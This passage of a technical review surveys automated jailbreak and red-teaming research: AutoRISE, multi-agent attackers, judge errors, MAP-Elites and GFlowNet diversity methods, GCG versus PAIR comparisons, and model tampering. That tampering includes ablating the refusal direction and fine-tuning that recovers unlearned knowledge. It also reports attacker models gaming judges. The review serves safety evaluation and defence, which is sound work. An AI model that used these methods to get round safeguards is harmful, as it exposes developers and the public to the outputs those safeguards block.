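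For the main results, the researchers ran AutoRISE on four moderately robust models, kept 200 of the successful prompts, and sent them unchanged to five models that had played no part in the search. On average, 40.0% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 23.0% for the best of eight existing prompt collections.

Much of that gain comes from one model. On GPT-4.1 mini, the AutoRISE prompts succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 37% for the best existing collection. That model is closely related to GPT-4.1, one of the four models used in the search. Without GPT-4.1 mini, the averages are 28.0% for AutoRISE and 19.5% for the best existing collection, a gain of 8.5 points. On GPT-5.2, the AutoRISE prompts succeeded 3% of the time.

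A second run searched on two more robust models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The program's initial kinds of attack almost never worked on them, so the agent had to add new ones. The 200 prompts from this run averaged 35.7% on the same five models, slightly less than the first set, but their results depended much less on similarity between models in the same family. Without GPT-4.1 mini they averaged 33.8%, and they reached 8.5% on GPT-5.2. This matches the competition of Dziemian and colleagues, where attacks that had broken robust models were the ones that transferred well.

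All these figures compare fixed sets of prompts, not searches with equal budgets. AutoRISE chose its prompts because they had already worked on several current models, while some of the older collections consist of plain harmful requests. The comparison therefore shows that the new prompts make a harder test, but not that AutoRISE would find more failures than PAIR or TAP for the same money. The two AutoRISE runs together cost $116, most of it for the judges, and took about 15 hours.

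### Changing the method during an attack

AutoRISE selects a program and then uses it for every request. *Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change its method during an attack. Several agents share the work, for example by planning, writing and reviewing a prompt, and a trained controller coordinates them. After each attempt, the controller can keep the arrangement, rewrite an agent's instructions, reorganise the team, or lock the arrangement to save the effort of further changes.

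The judge's verdict shows only that an attempt failed. Any of several agents could have caused the failure, so the controller also sees what each one received and produced. For example, if a reviewer pointed out a flaw in the draft but its notes never reached the agent that wrote the final version, the controller can connect those two agents for the next attempt.

Xing and colleagues compared their system with PAIR and with two earlier systems that also search over methods. AgenticRed evolves teams of agents, and EvoSynth evolves attack programs and repairs them when they fail. The table gives results on GPT-5.4. The agents ran on Mixtral, an open model, with up to eight million tokens per attack.

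| System | Success rate | Tokens per attack (millions) | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 59.0% | 2.85 | 21.6 |
| AgenticRed | 75.5% | 6.20 | 13.2 |
| EvoSynth | 76.5% | 5.85 | 12.4 |
| Learning to Coordinate | 78.0% | 3.75 | 8.8 |

Across six combinations of models, the new system beat EvoSynth by 1.4 to 4.5 points. With 159 requests and three attempts at each, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The token savings of 35.6% to 37.3% are much clearer. PAIR uses the fewest tokens but sends the most queries, so the best choice depends on whether the tester needs to save money or limit queries to the target.

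Training the controller mattered more than any other part of the design the researchers tested. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target, training raised the success rate from 75.0% to 84.5% and cut token use from 4.85 million to 3.35 million per attack. Removing the option to lock the arrangement hardly changed the success rate but raised token use to 4.25 million per attack.

The token counts exclude the tokens used in that training. For each training request, the researchers compared up to four possible decisions and continued the attack five times from each, so 512 requests could require about 10,000 partial attacks. At an assumed three million tokens each, these would use about 31 billion tokens. The finished system would have to run about 17,000 attacks on Llama to save that many tokens compared with EvoSynth. The true break-even point is probably lower, because EvoSynth also took resources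 to develop.

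## How can a search find failures that are real and varied?

A search can exploit the judge's mistakes as easily as the target's weaknesses. It may even find the mistakes first, because a harmless reply that the judge wrongly counts as a failure is often easier to produce than a real failure.

These mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose the operator of the heron chatbot wants to know whether it ever gives the bird away. It could do so in any words, so a language model has to judge the replies. One reply in 1,000 gives the bird away. The judge catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless replies. In 100,000 replies it will flag 90 real failures and 1,998 harmless replies, so only about 4% of the apparent failures are real. An attacker that then writes more questions like the "successful" ones will mostly be imitating questions that caused false alarms.

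### Judges and their errors

The cheapest judge is a program that looks for refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. A trained classifier estimates how likely a reply is to be harmful. A language model can mark replies according to written instructions. People can also judge the replies, but this is slow and expensive.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic judges with people. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 replies to disguised harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, and their median rating was treated as the correct score. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the human average, and error is the average gap between the judge's score and the human score for each reply. The last column compares how the judge and the people ranked jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5, where 1 means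 the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Judge | Bias | Error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Language model with PAIR's instructions | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Language model with StrongREJECT's instructions | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases gave misleading rankings, since it tended to put methods near the top that people put near the bottom. The moderation classifier's error looks small mainly because most replies were harmless. Its error was 0.76 on replies that people had rated above zero.

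StrongREJECT's instructions ask the model whether the reply refuses ($r$ is 1 if so and 0 if not), and how specific ($s$) and convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$(1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

If the heron chatbot says it would love to help and then chats about ponds, $r$ is 0, but $s$ and $c$ may both be 1, so the score is still 0. The comparison somewhat favours these instructions, because the labellers also judged responses by their usefulness to the attacker. But HarmBench's classifier, which other researchers had trained, did almost as well.

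Most of the overestimates came from replies that neither refused nor helped. An earlier paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic had a 43% success rate on GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the replies were generally empty or incoherent.

A jailbreak can make a model's answer worse. To test this, the researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model retrained to undo its safety training. Dolphin already answers harmful requests, so a jailbreak can change only the quality of the answer. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers the most. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on a harmless multiple-choice exam. The effect is weaker in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average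 performance loss of 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% on Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort.

The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests for each model. Translation into less common languages succeeded in 144 of the 150 cases according to a check for refusal phrases, 94 according to a trained classifier, and four according to a language model with StrongREJECT's instructions. It was the best of the eight attacks by the first two judges and the worst by the third. The researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

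The language model wasn't always the strictest judge, though. It accepted 56 of 150 replies to an attack based on a fictional story, while the classifier accepted none. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these replies, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) measured how often judges agreed on 100 replies. Two people agreed 83% of the time, and a person and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time, so GPT-4 was nearly as good a substitute for a human judge as another person. But an automatic judge can still be wrong about a whole class of replies. In a separate cybersecurity test, one accepted every attack the search had found, while human experts accepted 80% to 94%, depending on the target.

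### Attacks on the score

A judge that does well on a fixed set of replies may do badly in a search, because the search keeps trying until something scores highly. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against StruQ, a defence meant to stop a model from following instructions in the data it reads. The attacker had to make the model output a chosen term instead of doing the user's task, and its score depended on the probability the model assigned to that term.

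The attacker could write both the term and the text around it, and it soon learned to repeat one string many times. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so the score rose. This tendency has nothing to do with StruQ, so the high score didn't show whether the defence worked. An agent in *Claudini* exploited much the same tendency when it started its search from an input that already contained the target text. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none relied on a weakness in the scoring.

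Classifiers have other weaknesses that a search can find. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) note in *Stable-GFlowNet* that a classifier may give gibberish a harm score of 0.2 or 0.3 for no good reason. When they trained attackers on the classifier's score alone, the attackers ended up producing gibberish and found no successful attacks.

To remedy this, they gave a prompt no reward if an ordinary language model assigned too low a probability to its least likely tokens. They used only the few least likely tokens because adding up improbability over the whole prompt would penalise long prompts.

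An attacker can also drift towards an easier goal. If it is supposed to get the bird's name out of the heron chatbot, it may find that making the chatbot swear is easier and that the judge rewards this too. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) deals with this by multiplying scores instead of adding them. A language model marks the reply from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the intended goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$), and the reward is

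$$\frac{a\,(c + d)}{200}.$$

A reply rated 9 for both harm and detail scores 0.81 if it is also rated 9 for matching the goal, but only 0.09 if it is rated 1. Drifting to a different goal therefore lowers the score, provided the judge detects the change.

### Why a maximiser repeats itself

A perfect judge would not solve the problem of variety. Suppose that three questions make the heron chatbot fail 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. An attacker that chooses each question $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ has an average reward of

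$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x).$$

The best strategy is to ask the first question every time, because asking either of the other two lowers the average. The operator could then fix that one weakness and never learn about the others.

Kwon and colleagues saw nearly this result when they trained an attacker with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Of its 1,024 prompts, 91.7% succeeded, but they amounted to only three distinct attacks.

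### A grid of attacks

One solution is to make attacks compete only with others of the same kind. MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015, divides the possible solutions into a grid and keeps the best one found so far in each cell. Rainbow Teaming applies it to prompts, with ten types of risk along one side of the grid and ten styles of attack along the other. Each round has four steps:

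1. The program picks a prompt at random from the grid, and also picks a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced.
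4. The prompt with the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

A two-by-two grid for the heron chatbot might cross two subjects (the bird and the mathematician Heron) with two styles (plain questions and quiz clues). Each number is the share of replies that contain the forbidden word.

| | Plain question | Quiz clue |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Mathematician | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In the first update, the program picks the plain question about the bird, which asks what its treetop colony is called, and targets the cell to the right. The language model rewrites the question as a clue for a seven-letter word. Eight in ten replies to the new clue contain "heronry", so it scores 0.8 and replaces that cell's old clue, which scored 0.2.

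In the second update, the program picks this new clue and aims for the cell below. The language model keeps the clue format but asks whose formula gives the area of a triangle from its sides. His name has two spellings, and half the replies use "Heron" rather than "Hero", so the clue scores 0.5 and replaces the one that scored 0.1.

| | Plain question | Quiz clue |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.7 | 0.8 |
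| Mathematician | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A plain maximiser would have discarded the second discovery, since two known attacks already scored higher. The clue about the mathematician also took its form from the clue about the bird, so success in one cell can help with another. When Samvelyan and colleagues made the program start from scratch each time, or rewrite prompts only within their own cells, it found fewer successful attacks.

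Their judge compares two replies instead of scoring each one. They argue that language models' comparisons match human judgments more often than their scores do, and that once an attack has the highest possible score, a better attack can't score higher.

After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid as successful. Variety was measured with self-BLEU, which is high when the prompts in a set share many word sequences. Without the filter on similar prompts, success rose to 99%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search put near-copies of its best prompts in many cells.

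The attacks were also useful for training. After Llama 2 7B learned to refuse the prompts from 12 grids, the success rate of prompts from three other grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. But a new search against the trained model still filled its grid with prompts that succeeded 39% of the time, so testing only on the prompts from the three other grids would have greatly overstated the model's robustness to the method.

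The grid's main limitation is that someone has to choose its categories in advance. If every cell is about the bird or the mathematician, nothing steers the program toward prompts that make the chatbot say the word while translating from French. Categories can also describe features other than content. Nasr and colleagues used MAP-Elites with categories based on the length and diversity of the attacks, and it outperformed a simpler evolutionary search in only a few settings.

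### Rewards for novelty

An attacker can also earn a reward for each attack that differs from earlier ones, which requires no list of categories. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, train the attacker to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

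$R(y)$ is the judge's score for the reply. The second term, which Perez and colleagues also used, penalizes drifting from the starting model. A stronger penalty can reduce repetition, but it can also weaken the attacks, because the starting model may be bad at red teaming.

The third term favours prompts the attacker is unlikely to write. With $\lambda_E = 0.1$, the term adds 0.07 for a prompt the attacker writes half the time and 0.69 for one it writes once in a thousand times. Each $B_i$ measures how different a prompt is from earlier ones, so the tenth question about treetop colonies scores lower than the first, even if it works just as well.

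### Generated goals and several attempts

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* gets variety from the goals. A language model generates thousands of different goals, or extracts them from existing data, and writes a yes-or-no test for each. For the heron chatbot, one goal might be to make it name the bird in a poem, and the test would check whether the reply contains such a poem. The attacker receives one goal at a time, with an example prompt, and gets a higher reward if its own prompt is fairly similar to the example. Because the examples vary, this reward discourages the attacker from using the same prompt for every goal.

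An attacker can still use one trick for every goal, such as always asking for a limerick. The researchers therefore trained it to make five attempts in a row at each goal. After the first attempt, part of the reward is

$$1 - \max_{t<T} \text{sim}(p_t, p_T),$$

which is one minus the similarity between the new prompt $p_T$ and the most similar earlier one. To compare style rather than subject, the method first represents each prompt as a list of numbers and removes the part that the goals account for. Two limericks about different subjects then count as similar.

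An attacker can evidently game a measure of variety, just as it can game a judge. The researchers found that the attacker could raise its variety score by padding its prompts with arbitrary text, so they added a penalty for length.

The table gives results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. Higher variety scores mean that the prompts were less alike.

| Method | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
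|---|---|---|---|
| Example prompt only, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method produced much more variety, but its success rate fell by 17 points. Novelty rewards did worse than generated goals on both measures, though success varied so much between training runs that the 69% is approximate. The researchers also ran novelty rewards themselves for comparison with their own method, and may have tuned them less carefully than the inventors would have.

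The success rates in the table come from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which detects unsafe text but doesn't check whether the attacker achieved its assigned goal. Measured by the tests for each goal, the method with generated goals succeeded 15% of the time, and the two versions with several attempts only 3%. The attackers had largely learned to trigger the classifier without achieving their goals. Varied goals therefore produced more varied prompts, but few of the specific failures the goals described.

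The method worked better for prompt injection, where the goal's own test was the only measure of success. The success rate rose from 2% without training to 35% with the full method, while overall variety fell only from 0.23 to 0.20.

### Sampling in proportion to the reward

Generative flow networks replace the aim of maximising the reward with a different one. The attacker should write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

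$$\pi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x R(x).$$

For the three heron questions with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, $Z$ is 1.8, so the attacker should ask them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. It would succeed 70% of the time, compared with 90% for a maximiser, but it would find all three weaknesses.

The usual training method for language models lowers the loss

$$\big(\log Z + \log \pi(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2.$$

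For real prompts, $Z$ is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. The attacker has to learn an estimate of $Z$ during training, and a bad estimate can make training unstable or make the attacker keep producing only a few prompts.

Kwon and colleagues avoid this by comparing prompts in pairs:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2.$$

$Z$ is the same for both prompts, so it cancels out. If the attacker asks the first heron question eight times as often as the second, but its reward is only 1.5 times as high, the loss is $(\ln 8 - \ln 1.5)^2$, or about 2.8. Training then brings the two frequencies closer together. The method skips pairs with nearly equal rewards because a small difference may be noise from the target or the classifier.

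This approach makes a classifier's errors on gibberish especially damaging. There is far more gibberish than sensible text, so if the classifier gives each meaningless string even a small reward, an attacker that samples text in exact proportion to its reward will write almost nothing but gibberish.

The researchers compared several methods on a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Each method produced 1,024 prompts, and a program grouped the successful ones by meaning to count the distinct attacks.

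| Method | Success | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 37% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
| Earlier flow network | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The new method found about seven times as many distinct attacks as the earlier flow network, with almost no drop in success rate. But much of the gain came from filtering out gibberish rather than from comparing pairs. In a separate test, adding the filter to the older training method raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Switching to pairs then raised it to 108, and skipping pairs with similar rewards raised it to 121.

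The extra variety also helped defence. After the researchers trained the target to refuse the earlier flow network's attacks, Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded 22.5% of the time. After they trained it on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, the earlier network's attacks succeeded only 0.03% of the time. All this training used one very small target. On Gemma 3 4B, which the attacker had not trained against, the success rate fell to 15% and the number of distinct attacks fell to 35.

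### Coverage, variety and fidelity

A varied set of attacks can still miss whole categories of risk, or consist of prompts that no user would write. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measure these problems separately. They start from 14 written safety policies instead of a list of harmful requests, and let the attacker choose any violation of a policy. The paper, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, uses three measures besides success:

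- **Coverage** is the number of policies for which more than 10% of the attacker's prompts succeed.
- **Variety** is the average number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts for a policy.
- **Fidelity** measures how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. A small language model trained on real prompts measures how surprising each text is, and fidelity is the figure for real prompts divided by the figure for the attacker's. A value of 0.5 means that the attacker's prompts are about twice as surprising.

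The method first uses a language model to generate thousands of prompts per policy and tests them on the target. It then trains the attacker to prefer prompts that worked over prompts that didn't. To increase variety, it removes near-duplicates from the training examples. To increase fidelity, it adds pairs of successful prompts in which the preferred one looks more like a real user's. The table shows the effect against Llama 3.1 8B.

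| Attacker | Policies covered | Success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and variety | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training the attacker for success alone reduced both variety and fidelity. Removing near-duplicates then nearly doubled the number of topics, but reduced the number of policies by one and success by less than four points. An attacker trained for success, variety and fidelity together beat the untrained attacker on every measure.

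The researchers call this result Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could improve one measure without worsening another. The experiment shows that their attacker is better than the untrained one, but it can't rule out a better one still. The right trade-off also depends on the tester's goal, since high coverage helps to discover risks, variety helps to produce training data, and fidelity helps to estimate how often real users will encounter a failure.

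### What a success rate counts

The untrained version of Jailbreak-Zero had a success rate of 99.5% against GPT-4o and 21.1% against Llama 3.1 8B, but the two rates count different things, so they don't show that GPT-4o is easier to attack. The GPT-4o rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of 30 prompts worked, after those 30 were chosen as the most promising of 1,000 for each request. The Llama rate is the share of individual prompts for which all five of the model's replies were unsafe.

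The number of attempts alone can change a rate dramatically. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

An attack that works 10% of the time would have a success rate of 65% if it were tried ten times and any success counted. Two papers could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% for the same attack on the same model.

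Readers can't reliably convert between the success rate for one attempt and the rate for several, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose the attack works 20% of the time on half the requests and never on the rest. The average for a single attempt is still 10%, but with ten attempts the attack succeeds on only about 45% of requests.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing the number of attempts can change which attack looks better. On Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewords a request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 attempts, while a fixed fictional template succeeded on 32% with one attempt. When both had up to five attempts, the template succeeded on 66% and the rewording method on 16%. The second test also allowed the rewording method only one starting point instead of five, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

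Repeating a plain request can also produce failures, as Luo and Han's results showed. Nguyen and colleagues took 50 harmful requests that Llama 2 had refused when asked once, and sent each one 100 times without changing it. The check for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request, and the language model judge did so for half of them. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. A fair test of an attack therefore compares it with the plain request, using the same judge and the same number of attempts.

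The choice of requests also affects a method's score. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, were for essentially the same thing, so one successful trick could count as 24 successes. Other collections contained questions that nobody could answer without more information, or that GPT-4 readily answered without a jailbreak. Such requests can raise or lower a method's score by several points even if the method is no better or worse at finding failures.

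## How much more does a tester find with the weights?

A tester who has a model's weights can also send it ordinary text, and so can still use every black-box attack. The benefit of having the weights is therefore the additional failures they allow the tester to find. Most published comparisons are instead between the success rates of one white-box method and one black-box method, often measured on different models.

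### HarmBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, with the same requests and judge for every method. It also fixed the length of the replies, because changing it could shift a success rate by up to 30%. A reply counted as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if it did it badly, so that weak models wouldn't look safe just because they were weak. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

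The published averages are 54.3% for GCG, 45.2% for TAP and 40.7% for PAIR. But GCG needs the weights, so its average covers only 19 open models. The other two cover 29 models, including three early Claude models on which neither method exceeded 10%. The next table gives every method's average over the same 19 models.

| Method | What it needs from the target | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients | 54.3% |
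| TAP, with prompts found on GPT-4 and reused | Nothing | 53.6% |
| AutoDAN | Token probabilities | 52.3% |
| TAP | Text | 51.2% |
| PAIR | Text | 45.7% |
| AutoPrompt | Gradients | 43.7% |
| UAT, an older token-swapping method | Gradients | 30.8% |
| GBDA | Gradients | 29.8% |
| PEZ | Gradients | 29.0% |
| The plain request | Text | about 29% |

GCG's lead over TAP shrinks from nine points to three. Three of the five gradient methods barely improved on sending the request unchanged, so having the weights helped little without a good search method. TAP's result may also be too low, because the researchers saved money by replacing the GPT-4 evaluator that normally guides it with the open model Mixtral. Prompts from a separate TAP run, which used GPT-4 as both judge and target, did almost as well as GCG, even though that run never queried the 19 models.

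The averages combine very different results for different targets. On the three Llama 2 models, which had unusually heavy safety training, GCG succeeded 33.3% of the time and TAP 12.3%. On R2D2, a model that the researchers had trained against GCG, GCG succeeded 5.5% of the time and TAP 60.8%. On the other 15 models, GCG was slightly ahead, at 61.8% to 58.4%.

The researchers trained R2D2 to refuse a pool of 180 adversarial strings, and used GCG to update some of them at every training step. This training made GCG's strings fail but protected the model much less against fluent prompts.

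A tester with the weights can use both GCG and TAP. Taking the better of the two on each model gives an average of 58.9%, compared with 51.2% for TAP alone. This 7.7-point gain is a rough estimate of what GCG added to a black-box search in 2024. It is probably too low, because the two methods may have broken different requests on the same model, in which case running both would have found more.

### A gap that comes mostly from the models

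*SoK* includes a newer test, with 20 attacks, nine defences, 11 models and 100 harmful requests. Six of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, are hosted, meaning a company serves them and keeps the weights. The other five are fairly small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Sixteen of the attacks are black-box and ran on all 11 models, while the other four need a local copy of the target.

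| Attacks | Targets | Plain requests | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Open | 36.0% | 42.3% | 20.9% |
| Black-box | Open | 36.0% | 36.8% | 20.8% |
| Black-box | Hosted | 10.3% | 26.5% | 11.3% |

Comparing only the first and last rows, 42.3% and 26.5%, overstates the advantage of white-box attacks, because 10.3 of the 15.8 points between them appear when the attacks stay the same and only the models change. The hosted models differ from the open ones in size, safety training and the policies of the companies that serve them. On the same open models, white-box attacks led by 5.5 points without a defence and by almost nothing with one. The last column also mixes different defences, since four of the nine need the weights and so ran only on the open models.

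On the open models, black-box attacks turned 21.2% of the replies from harmless to harmful and 20.3% from harmful to harmless, so plain requests did almost as well overall. Many of the attacks disguise the request, and small models often failed to interpret the disguised version. Ministral 8B, for example, answered 55.2% of the plain requests but an average of 24.8% under attack. On the hosted models, the attacks turned 20.4% of replies from harmless to harmful and 4.2% from harmful to harmless.

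The white-box average is also fragile because it covers only four methods, with success rates from 8.2% to 72.2%. The lowest rate is GCG's, which is far below the rate for plain requests. *SoK* lists GCG's batch size as 1. If that is the number of candidate swaps per step, usually 512, the search could not test several swaps and keep the best, which is the step that makes GCG work. Without GCG, the white-box average rises to 53.6%.

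The two best methods in the white-box group, IFSJAttack and AutoDAN, search using the model's output scores, not gradients. The two gradient methods averaged 18.0%. A black-box method, GPTFuzzer, beat all four on these models with 84.6%. So *SoK* gives little reason to think that gradients in particular helped, though a better configuration of GCG might have changed that.

Searches with and without the weights can succeed almost equally often when testers have larger budgets and tune their attacks to the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO, a defence that adds an optimised safety prompt to the input. Their reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and their gradient attack, which uses the weights, 96%. They generally recommend searching in text because they consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable.

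For inputs that a user could type, access to the weights seems to add a few points on most models and much more on a few, most clearly Llama 2. A tester can't know beforehand whether a new model will resemble Llama 2.

### What each search costs

GCG evaluations and PAIR queries involve different work, so their counts aren't directly comparable. GCG makes 256,000 evaluations per run, nearly 13,000 times the 20 or so queries in a successful PAIR attack, but each evaluation is one pass over a short text on the attacker's own hardware. Each PAIR query requires one model to write the prompt, the target model to generate a whole reply on someone else's hardware, and a third model to judge the result.

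A rough calculation can compare GCG and PAIR in the same units. Suppose each GCG evaluation processes 100 tokens and each PAIR query uses 3,000 tokens across the three models. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG needs 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip, to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights. Suppose also that the chip rents for $2 an hour and the hosted models cost an average of $5 per million tokens.

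| | GCG on an open 7B model | PAIR on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 256,000 | 20 |
| Tokens processed | 25.6 million | 60,000 |
| Rounds that must run one after another | 500 | 3 |
| Money | $0.67 | $0.30 |
| Who else can see the attempts | Nobody | The company serving the model |

GCG processes over 400 times as many tokens as PAIR but costs only about twice as much, because computation on a small local model is cheap. If the hosted models were 100 times the size of the open one, GCG would use only about four times as much computation. The waiting time differs because GCG can test the 512 candidates in each step together but must choose one before starting the next step. PAIR can run its conversations in parallel, each with at most three rounds.

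The price per success also matters more than the price per attempt. With these assumed prices and the HarmBench success rates, a success on Vicuna 7B would cost about $1.00 with GCG and $0.60 with PAIR, while a success on Llama 2 7B would cost about $2.10 with GCG and $3.20 with PAIR. Which method is cheaper depends on how well the target resists persuasion.

If the company returned the necessary probabilities, sending all of GCG's candidates to a hosted model would cost about $128 at the assumed price. As with AISI's one-bit search, the number of queries would probably be a bigger problem for the attacker than the cost. Searching on an open model avoids both problems if the attack then transfers to the hosted model.

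A developer testing its own model doesn't mind being noticed, so it only needs to compare the methods on computing time and staff time. Black-box methods can take less staff time, since existing automated attacks need extensive tuning, as Nasr and colleagues note. The query counts in papers aren't enough to decide the comparison, because each method's code counts queries differently. *SoK*, for example, reports an average of 16.4 queries for GCG, which it allowed up to 500 steps.

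### Attacks that no user could type

Someone who runs the model can feed in any embeddings, including ones that match no real token. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, a suffix of 20 positions has 81,920 values to adjust, and gradient descent works on them as smoothly as it does on the pixels of an image.

The attacker can also intervene later in the computation. Each layer of the model passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer, and the attacker can add something to that list or take something away. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in this space largely controls whether a model refuses. If $h$ is the list of activations and $r$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

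$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

removes whatever part of $h$ points along $r$ and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the heron chatbot's activations shifted in one consistent direction whenever it was about to withhold the bird's name. Removing that component might make it answer, although nothing in the user's question had changed.

Finally, the attacker can change the weights themselves, by deleting some or fine-tuning the model on a few examples. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune at low cost, leaves the original weights in place and trains a much smaller set that it adds to them.

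*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls all these attacks model tampering. Users of a closed model generally can't carry them out, except for fine-tuning, which some companies sell as a service. The paper cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to undo GPT-3.5's safeguards.

A successful tampering attack can reveal whether a model still has an ability that its developer tried to suppress, but for most closed models it doesn't reveal an input that a user could send. Suppose an operator trains the heron chatbot to forget that herons exist. If the chatbot names them again after a little fine-tuning on cookery articles, it must have kept the knowledge, because the articles didn't supply it. If it names them only after fine-tuning on a bird guide, it may have relearned the name from the guide.

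Attacks on embeddings can mislead in a similar way. With 81,920 free values, an attacker can probably make a model give a chosen answer to one question, even if the model has learned nothing about what the answer means. Che and colleagues guarded against this by requiring each attack to work on any question, including questions not used in the search.

### Tampering as a stress test

Che and colleagues applied these attacks to unlearning, which means training a model to lose a particular kind of knowledge. They used eight methods to train Llama 3 8B to lose biology knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They saved each method's model at eight points during training and added one published model, for a total of 65. On each model, they tried five kinds of input attack, including GCG and PAIR, and six kinds of tampering.

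A multiple-choice test measured how much of the knowledge remained. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%. The table gives the score of the best version from each of five of the methods.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
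| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester limited to input attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering brought almost all of it back. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted these attacks much better, but its models often had trouble writing fluent text, so the training had damaged them in other ways.

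Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, which could have taught the model a few answers. But so little training is unlikely to rebuild most of what the original model knew, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also recovered some of that knowledge from several models. More likely, most of these methods only hid the knowledge.

Che and colleagues also propose using tampering to estimate how badly a model could behave under input attacks that nobody has invented yet. They borrow the idea from safety engineering, where a building has to withstand several times the load it is meant to carry. Searching with inputs can only give a lower bound on the worst behaviour, because a better search might always find something worse. Tampering might give an estimate that input attacks rarely exceed.

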